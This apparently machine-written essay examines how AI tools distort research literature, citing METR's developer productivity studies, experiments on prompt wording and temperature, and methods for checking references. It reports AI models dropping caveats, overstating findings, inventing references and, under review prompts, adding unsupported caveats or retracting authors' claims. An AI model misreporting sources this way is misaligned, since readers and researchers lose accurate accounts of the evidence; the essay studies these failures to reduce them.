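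Disagreement was preserved less well. A text that described three views of data privacy kept an average of 0.91 of the three, as measured by keywords, and 41% of the final versions no longer acknowledged that each approach has drawbacks. In texts with four competing arguments, the two that people usually find more persuasive kept 25% of their content, compared with 14% for the other two. In a literature review, the equivalent would be losing a valid but unexciting limitation because stronger points surround it.

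Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text. Readers of the original library story averaged 81% on four factual questions, compared with 42% for readers of the final version. The second group did well on the cost of the project (78%) and public support for it (88%), but almost nobody in it knew how many jobs the project would create (2%) or who had voted against it (1%). The most likely reason is that the final version no longer contained those two facts, so the result doesn't show that AI text is harder to remember.

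This loss appears in the paper's abstract alongside a gain in credibility, but the two results come from different texts. Credibility rose for the sweetener texts, whose final versions scored 0.6 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale. The original sweetener texts were deliberately extreme, with phrases such as "mathematical fact" at the assertive end, so almost any rewrite might have seemed more credible. Readers of the shortened library story rated it as less sufficient than the original, which suggests they noticed something was missing.

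Research differs from this chain. A finding might go through two or three AI rewrites before reaching a later paper, with people reading it in between. Readers of a paper can also usually check the source, whereas the library story had no references. Every step in the chain used the same model and an instruction that invited more cuts. The figure of 8.8 out of 26 therefore doesn't measure how much a scientific finding loses. The early steps are the most relevant because real chains are short. In those steps, the model dropped quotes, percentages and qualifications but kept names and the overall subject.

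### Why AI safety is exposed

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of its findings first appear as preprints, company documents or posts on forums such as LessWrong, so they reach readers before any journal has reviewed them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, labels some of its publications as notes that have had less review than its research posts, but a summary can easily omit that label.

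Findings about AI also go out of date unusually fast. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model can complete half of the time. In a January 2026 article on the limits of this method, a researcher at METR (2026) notes that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper. At that rate they double every three and a half months. A review that took six months to write would understate the current figure by a factor of about three when it came out, even if it reported every source correctly.

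The same article complains about readers who mistake the time horizon for how long an AI can work on its own. In an earlier piece on how it communicates its findings, METR (2025) says that many people also thought the result covered all tasks, when it covered only software tasks that a program can score. METR wished its blog post had made this clearer. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the test tasks fell in the range from one to four hours, where most of 2025's progress took place. Transformer's article *Against the METR graph* takes the graph's popularity as a sign that flawed research can win over even experts if it looks rigorous.

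None of these misreadings required an AI summary. People were already leaving out the limits of a famous result, so any study of AI's effect on the field would need to measure how often human writers do this.

Outsiders often can't replicate findings. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined whether AI is speeding up research at the company, and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. A later paper that says only "twice as fast" would omit this range. A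 reader could find the range in METR's report, but couldn't check most of the evidence behind it.

Even publication dates can mislead. On 9 November 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, containing observations from 23 September. The summary refers readers to the fuller assessment of Anthropic, which had come out four days earlier and drew on much more internal information. A tool that ranks the newest page first would therefore put older evidence, based on less information, ahead of the fuller assessment. METR also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it, which a one-sentence account would probably omit.

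### A study that needs its restrictions

METR's 2025 study of programmers illustrates how much a summary of an AI finding has to include, and how soon it can be out of date. The study is not a documented case of an AI error spreading through the literature.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers list real tasks from software projects they already worked on. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. They measured the change in time as

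S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted it for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. The result was +19%, meaning that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

"AI slows programmers down by 19%" is short and leaves out nearly everything that limits the result.

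| What a summary should keep | In the study | What readers might otherwise assume |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16 experienced developers with moderate experience of AI | All programmers |
| Projects | Large, mature projects they had worked on for five years on average | New or unfamiliar code as well |
| Tasks | 246 tasks of about two hours each | Work that takes days or weeks |
| Tools | Those of February to June 2025, mainly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | Today's tools |
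| Comparison | AI allowed or not allowed | AI used for every task |
| Measure | Time to finish a task | The value or amount of work done |
| Uncertainty | Between 2% and 39% longer | Exactly 19% |

The restriction to familiar projects is especially important because it probably helps explain the result. Developers slowed down more on tasks they knew well, and many reported that AI did badly in large, complicated projects. Becker and colleagues warn against overgeneralizing and say their results are consistent with substantial speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

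"19% less productive" is also slightly wrong, because a developer whose tasks take 19% longer finishes about 16% fewer tasks per hour (1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84).

A tool with access to only the abstract could still write a fairly good summary. The abstract gives the number of developers and tasks, the developers' experience, the kind of project, the tools and the dates. It leaves out the confidence interval and the warning against overgeneralizing.

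METR expected people to overgeneralize the result. According to its piece on communication, it considered leading with the finding that developers overestimate their speedup, which it thought was more robust, but decided that this would play down an effect it had measured. METR also writes its own summaries at several lengths, because it expects that people with less context will otherwise write them. In one of the shortest, part of a progress report, METR calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI "in a specific relevant setting". Even a very short summary can therefore include the date and setting of a finding.

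### What METR found later

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools and more developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. In a survey, 30 to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI would probably have helped most.

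The ten developers who were also in the first study took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a slowdown. METR still thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, partly because of what participants said, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (METR, 2026).

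METR (2026) later asked different questions in a survey of 349 technical workers, including researchers, engineers and PhD students, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. The median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR expected this gap because people do more minor tasks when they can do them quickly.

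There are good reasons to think these estimates are too high. METR's staff, who knew that developers in the 2025 study had misjudged their speed by about 40 percentage points, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also lean towards enthusiasts.

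METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

| When METR gathered or published the data | What it compared | Result with AI, or with the newer model |
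|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Tasks with and without AI, 16 developers | 19% more time |
| From August 2025 | Tasks with and without AI, 10 of the same developers | 18% less time, unreliable |
| From August 2025 | Tasks with and without AI, 47 new developers | 4% less time, unreliable |
| February to April 2026 | Workers' own estimates of speed | 3 times as fast |
| November 2026 | People using a newer or an older model | 1.8 times as fast |

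The five numbers in the table can't be read as a trend, because no two of the last three rows measure the same thing and the pilot had no group working without AI. A review could quote all five correctly and still wrongly report that METR had measured a slowdown turning into a large speedup within a year and a half. AI tools improved a great deal over that time, and the true effect probably moved in that direction, but METR never measured that trend. A tool that combines many sources is especially likely to make this mistake, since each number would have a working citation that supports it.

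Other late-2026 evidence doesn't clearly fit such a trend either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee. A model can fall short of that standard and still save a person a lot of time, so this doesn't contradict METR's results. But a summary that reduced both to whether AI is "good at research" would make them seem to conflict.

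### How METR's update appeared elsewhere

The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) describes posts that presented the February update as new research showing an 18% productivity boost. METR had said almost the opposite about how far to trust that number. It is unknown whether people or AI tools wrote those posts.

The update's wording may not have helped. It describes the result for the original developers as "a speedup of -18%", which taken literally is a slowdown. It also gives the 2025 slowdown as 20% in its first sentence and 19% further down. Careful readers can work out what METR meant, but a tool that extracts a single sentence could easily get the sign or the number wrong.

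Software writes some of the pages about METR's work, and their quality varies. PulseAugur's *METR study finds AI adoption complicates developer productivity measurement* is labeled as written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. The summary correctly states that METR thinks its data probably underestimate the gains from AI and that it is redesigning the study.

METR's announcement explains the change and the reasons for it at length, but an item on the site AIToolly, probably also machine-written, says that the announcement gives neither reasons nor details. The item says that its source text consisted only of the headline and the word "Comments", as on a page of links. Whatever wrote it had apparently never seen the announcement and presented the gaps in its source text as omissions by METR. A later tool that retrieved the item could report that METR had been secretive about its methods.

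A third example comes from the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people interested in AI safety post. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the second experiment and estimates a 20% speedup under one set of assumptions. The post says that these assumptions deliberately favor high speedups and that none of the numbers is a best guess. The forum's automatic SummaryBot opens its summary by saying that the author found effects "ranging from 5% to 25% speedup depending on context". The numbers may well be right, but the summary presents hypothetical estimates as findings.

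These three pages show that machine-written accounts of AI research are already on the open web, where search tools can find them alongside METR's own pages. Three pages are too few to show how often such errors happen.

### Literature reviews on arXiv

Review articles can bring AI summaries into the literature in bulk, because a review may describe hundreds of papers and later authors often cite the review instead of reading those papers. In 2025, arXiv stopped considering reviews and position papers in computer science, the section that holds much of the research on AI, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The Decoder reports that arXiv was responding to what it called a flood of these articles, many of them written with AI.

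The rule moves the decision from moderators, who have time only for quick checks, to reviewers, who at least read the whole article. It should keep out reviews that nobody has read closely. But it doesn't cover other fields or the "related work" sections of ordinary papers, where the economist's sentence about melatonin would be. Authors can also post a rejected review somewhere else. The Stanford Digital Repository responded by inviting Stanford authors to deposit such papers there and get a DOI immediately. A tool that searches the whole web could still find them.

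404 Media first gave the impression that arXiv had stopped accepting any computer science articles still under peer review, when the rule covers only reviews and position papers. A human reporter had overgeneralized, and the site later corrected the article and added a note explaining the mistake. A tool that had stored the first version, or another site that had copied it, would still have the error.

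Peer review protects against AI errors only if reviewers do the reading, and 404 Media notes that some have been caught using ChatGPT to cut corners. A second check is most useful when it misses different errors from the first. As an invented example, suppose a model writing a literature review lets 30% of overstatements through, and a peer reviewer also misses 30% of overstatements. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, 9% of the overstatements survive. If the reviewer relies on a similar model that misses exactly the same ones, all 30% do. Real cases will lie somewhere in between.

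AI reviewers could also encourage distortion, because they favor confident papers over tentative ones but also favor paragraphs with redundant caveats. Authors who learn this may overstate their findings or hedge them too much, and the next AI tool will summarize the distorted claims.

### What is missing for AI safety

There is almost no direct evidence about how often AI safety papers misreport earlier findings because of AI tools. In nearby fields, researchers have counted invented references in papers at machine-learning conferences, and Singha Roy and colleagues found misleading conclusions in reports by research agents. It is reasonable to expect similar problems in AI safety, since its researchers use the same models and many publish at the same conferences. But AI safety researchers know more than most about how models fail, which could make them more careful. Nobody seems to have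 measured which of these matters more.

Researchers could start with METR's 2025 study by collecting every sentence that cites it in later papers, company reports and forum posts, and recording which of the seven restrictions in the table each sentence keeps. Sentences written after February 2026 should also mention the update. To find out whether AI is responsible for missing restrictions, the researchers would have to ask the citing authors whether they had read the paper or used a summary, because the text alone doesn't show this. They would also need a comparison with a study from before ChatGPT, since people were dropping restrictions long before then.

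A second check would be to look for claims that papers repeat without going back to the original source. If several papers make the same mistake about METR's study, such as giving the wrong number of developers, they probably copied it from one another or from the same summary. Tracing the mistake through the papers' references and dates would come closest to observing the loop directly.

### When AI finds the errors

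The same tools can also catch mistakes before they spread. Zyskind's models rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims they had made when they checked the cited papers one at a time, and GPT-6 Astra was fairly good at finding overstated claims in published computer science papers.

Checking each sentence against the source it cites is a better safeguard than asking a model what is wrong with a whole paper, because models do better with a specific claim and a passage to compare it with. False alarms still limit its usefulness, since an author who gets many may stop reading the warnings.

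The formula for R gives a rough idea of how many authors would have to run such a check. With three later papers for each wrong one, checks must catch more than two-thirds of the errors to stop them from spreading. A check as good as Zyskind's, which caught 91%, would be more than enough if everyone used it. If only half of authors did, it would catch about 46% of the errors, R would be 1.6, and the errors would keep spreading. About three-quarters of authors would have to use it to bring R below 1. Zyskind's test involved a different kind of error, so the 91% may not apply to exaggerated findings, but improving the check would not help much if half of the field didn't run it.

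## How can a researcher get a faithful account of the literature?

A remedy has to be easy enough for researchers to use routinely. The easiest is to add a sentence to the prompt, but the most obvious wording can make summaries worse.

### Which instructions help?

In their study of overgeneralization, Peters and Chin-Yee tried three requests on the same 100 medical abstracts. The first asked only for a summary. The second told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved answers in earlier research. The third added "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". Of the original abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, and the table shows how many of the 100 summaries did for each request.

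| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Asking for accuracy multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions nearly doubled, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose by just six. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell, from 31 to 24, and that could be chance. The step-by-step request had no significant effect overall, but broad conclusions became much more common with DeepSeek and less common with LLaMA 3.3.

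Peters and Chin-Yee compare the backfire to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. They also suggest that developers could add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense, and users could type the same instruction. The instruction would almost certainly lower the counts in the table, because the coding largely tracks tense, but it wouldn't restore a dose or comparison that the summary left out.

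Asking newer models for accuracy can cause the opposite problem. When Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to revise authors' paragraphs for accuracy, it added unsupported caveats. It also retracted the authors' claims as often as it did when asked for a paragraph that would survive peer review. Asking it to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants produced fewer caveats, but still far more than asking for polishing. Revising a paragraph isn't the same as summarizing a paper, but "accurate" may be too vague for both because it doesn't specify what the model should leave unchanged.

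Belem and colleagues tried more specific wording, adding three instructions one at a time: "Preserve semantics of the original text", "Do not hallucinate" and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the share of paraphrased scientific findings that changed in certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged over five models. For findings rewritten as news, it fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

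Of the three instructions, only the one about certainty corrected the tilt towards overconfidence. With none of them, paraphrases became more certain about 1.4 times as often as they became less certain. With all three, the two were about equally common. This helps someone who reads hundreds of summaries, because the errors will partly cancel out. Someone who needs one particular finding still has about a 40% chance of getting an altered version, though most of the changes are slight. The instruction is still worth adding because it takes almost no effort.

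For clinical trials, it also helps to have the model check for spin before it interprets the result. Yun and colleagues wrote a prompt in which they defined spin, asked whether the abstract contained any, and then asked how beneficial the treatment was. They also told the model that abstracts with spin "should be treated with a higher level of skepticism". The average gap between ratings of spun and unspun cancer abstracts fell from 3.38 points to 1.14, not far above the 0.71 for human experts.

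Surprisingly, this worked better than telling the models which abstracts contained spin, which reduced the gap only to 1.94. The prompt may have made models discount the claims in every abstract, which would shrink the gap without improving their interpretation. The remedy was also weaker on 150 abstracts from other medical fields, where it helped less than correct labels, which reduced the gap from 1.99 to 1.05. Giving each model its own earlier judgment about spin didn't help at all.

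Another common method is to have the model criticize its own answer and then fix it. Liao and colleagues tested this on authors' paragraphs. After one round, GPT-5.5 had retracted 10.8% of the authors' claims and GPT-6 Astra 25.3%, compared with 0.6% and 7.9% when these models revised without reviewing first. Claude Opus 5.5 retracted only 1.2%. One paper stated that a network "has better stability properties", and a revision disclaimed that claim. A reader could mistake such a disclaimer in a summary for the authors' own view.

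Telling the model not to write defensively only partly works, according to *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026). The paper proposes that a separate review step decide which points need clarifying, while the writer works within fixed limits on content.

### Does less randomness make summaries more faithful?

Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. If a word has probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T

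chance of choosing the word ∝ p^(1/T)

Lowering a model's temperature makes its wording more consistent, but makes it more cautious only if the cautious wording was already more likely. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has a 60% chance of writing that melatonin "improves" sleep and a 40% chance of writing "may improve". At 0.7, the chance of "improves" rises to 64%. At 0, the model always picks the most likely word, which is called greedy decoding, so it writes "improves" every time. If "may improve" had been more likely, the model would have kept the hedge every time.

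That helps to explain two results that seem to conflict.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | From 2023 to early 2025 | Five models, most of them small, tested in 2026 |
| Task | Summarize an abstract | Rewrite a single sentence |
| Temperature 0 compared with | 0.7 | 1, leaving out the least likely words |
| Measure | Any broad conclusion, usually in the present tense | Any change in how certain the text sounds |
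| Result at temperature 0 | Odds of a broad conclusion 76% lower | Changes in certainty 9 to 20% more common |

The measures differ enough that both results could be true of the same text. "Melatonin helped the nurses fall asleep sooner" is in the past tense and about particular people, so Peters and Chin-Yee would not count it as broad. If the paper's wording was "may have helped", Belem and colleagues would count the same sentence as a distortion.

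The tasks may matter too. Belem and colleagues asked models to paraphrase scientific findings without copying phrases from the source. A model summarizing an abstract can keep its cautious wording, and may do so more reliably at temperature 0. If the model has to find new words, it can't keep that wording, and the most probable replacement may be less cautious. Nobody seems to have tested this. A good test would apply both measures to the same summaries from LLaMA 3.3, which was in both studies and whose certainty distortion increased most under greedy decoding.

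Peters and Chin-Yee recommend temperature 0 when the stakes are high. Their estimate implies that a model that draws broad conclusions in half of its summaries would do so in about 19% at that setting, but the plausible range is 10 to 33%, and the estimate comes from only 400 of their 4,900 summaries. Given the opposite result for certainty, it's hard to recommend the setting in general, and many chatbots don't let users change it. It also doesn't protect against spin, since Yun and colleagues ran all their models at temperature 0.

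### Checking that references exist

If two or more chatbots without search list the same paper, it probably exists. In Naser's audit, 16.5% of the titles listed by only one chatbot matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those listed by two and 95.6% of those listed by three or more.

Naser's claim of a 5.8-fold improvement over trusting one model overstates the benefit, because the 16.5% baseline covers only titles that no other model named, which are the most suspicious ones on any list. Across all ten models, about 58% of citations were real, so a typical user would go from 58% to about 96%. A user of GPT-5 mini, the most accurate model, would start at nearly 89%.

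Asking one model the same question three times works almost as well. Of the references that appeared at least twice, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared once. Either method takes at least three times as many queries. When comparing models, it probably helps to choose models from different developers, because GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano had far more titles in common than most pairs did.

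Checking for agreement between AI-generated lists favors famous papers, which models reproduce most reliably. An obscure but relevant trial is likely to appear in only one list and fail the check. Agreement also can't show that a paper supports the claim. Looking up each title in a database is usually a better use of time, and it doesn't penalize obscure papers as long as the database includes them.

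Software can do the lookup, but its mistakes depend on how it scores a match. Naser used

score = 0.6 × title match + 0.2 × author match + 0.2 × year match

with each match scored out of 100 and a pass mark of 80. Suppose a model cites the Lisbon trial under an English translation of its title, and the databases list only the Portuguese one. Even with the right authors and year, the reference scores about 40 and looks invented. A reference with a real title, the right year and entirely made-up authors scores 80 and passes. Work that the databases don't cover fails too, however carefully someone cites it.

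How much to trust a warning also depends on where the references came from. Suppose a checker catches 90% of invented references and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. In a chatbot's list where 42 of 100 references are invented, it would flag about 41, including 38 invented ones. In 1,000 references from published papers, with perhaps three invented, it would flag about 53, including 50 real ones. A flag on a published reference is therefore weak evidence of fabrication by itself, but it is a reason to search for the original title or the DOI.

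### Do links to the source passage help?

Many tools now link each claim to the passage it came from. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed links make researchers more careful. They had 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edit two AI-written texts of about 300 words on plans for exploring and settling Mars, using a different interface for each text. In the simpler interface, clicking a highlighted sentence brought up the original passage. The other, PaperTrail, split both the AI's answers and the papers into separate claims and matched them. It also listed in red any relevant claims from the papers that the answers had left out.

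People trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they didn't edit its text significantly more. They also found the extra information cluttered, and the suggested 20 minutes per task left little time to use it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that doubt alone doesn't change what people do when checking takes effort.

That seems right, but the study can't show whether the final texts were more accurate. It measured reliance by how many characters people changed, and restoring a missing "may" changes very few. It also compared two kinds of links, so it doesn't show whether ordinary passage links are better than none. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 participants, including some who rushed through without using the tools, and outside a study such people are the most likely to accept an AI's text unchecked.

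PaperTrail's list of omissions is a good idea because a linked passage can support a sentence without showing what the sentence leaves out. For example, a passage about nurses falling asleep nine minutes sooner would support a summary of the Lisbon trial but not mention the dropouts. The list isn't complete, though, because the software that extracts claims misses some. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested it, it found 88% of the claims people had marked in biomedical abstracts and 62% of the claims in a second set, which another AI model had written.

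There is little evidence on how often people open the sources behind such links. In Asta's logs, few readers of its reports clicked through to a paper, which suggests that most people won't do so routinely.

### Reading one decisive paper through a tool

Close checking makes more sense for the one or two papers on which a decision or argument depends, because checking every paper this way would use up most of the time that a tool saves. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but most of its steps address errors that researchers have measured.

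1. Find the latest version of the paper and check for corrections or a retraction. Attach the full text, in its original language if possible, so that the tool doesn't have to rely on an abstract or a search result.
2. Before reading the summary, open the methods section to see who took part, what the researchers compared and which outcome they chose as the main one. Then find that outcome in the results, with its confidence interval.
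3. Ask the tool narrow questions, such as whether the main outcome differed between the groups. Request the exact sentence behind each answer, and search the paper for it, because a model can invent a quotation too.
4. Read the limitations, and follow the number of participants from the start of the study to the final analysis.
5. Compare the summary with the paper on the points in the table below, and correct it by hand. Another round of AI revision could add new errors.

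| Compare | Where to look | In the Lisbon trial | Warning sign in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Methods, and the count of participants in the results | 140 night-shift nurses at two hospitals, a quarter of whom dropped out | "Shift workers" |
| Comparison | Methods | Melatonin or a placebo | "Effective", without "compared with" |
| Effect size | Results for the main outcome | Nine minutes sooner on average | "Improves sleep", with no number |
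| Date and duration | Methods, including the version of any software tested | Six weeks of treatment | Present tense, with no time limit |

The corrected summary of the Lisbon trial might read: "In a six-week trial at two Lisbon hospitals, night-shift nurses who took melatonin fell asleep about nine minutes sooner than those who took a placebo, but a quarter of the 140 nurses dropped out."
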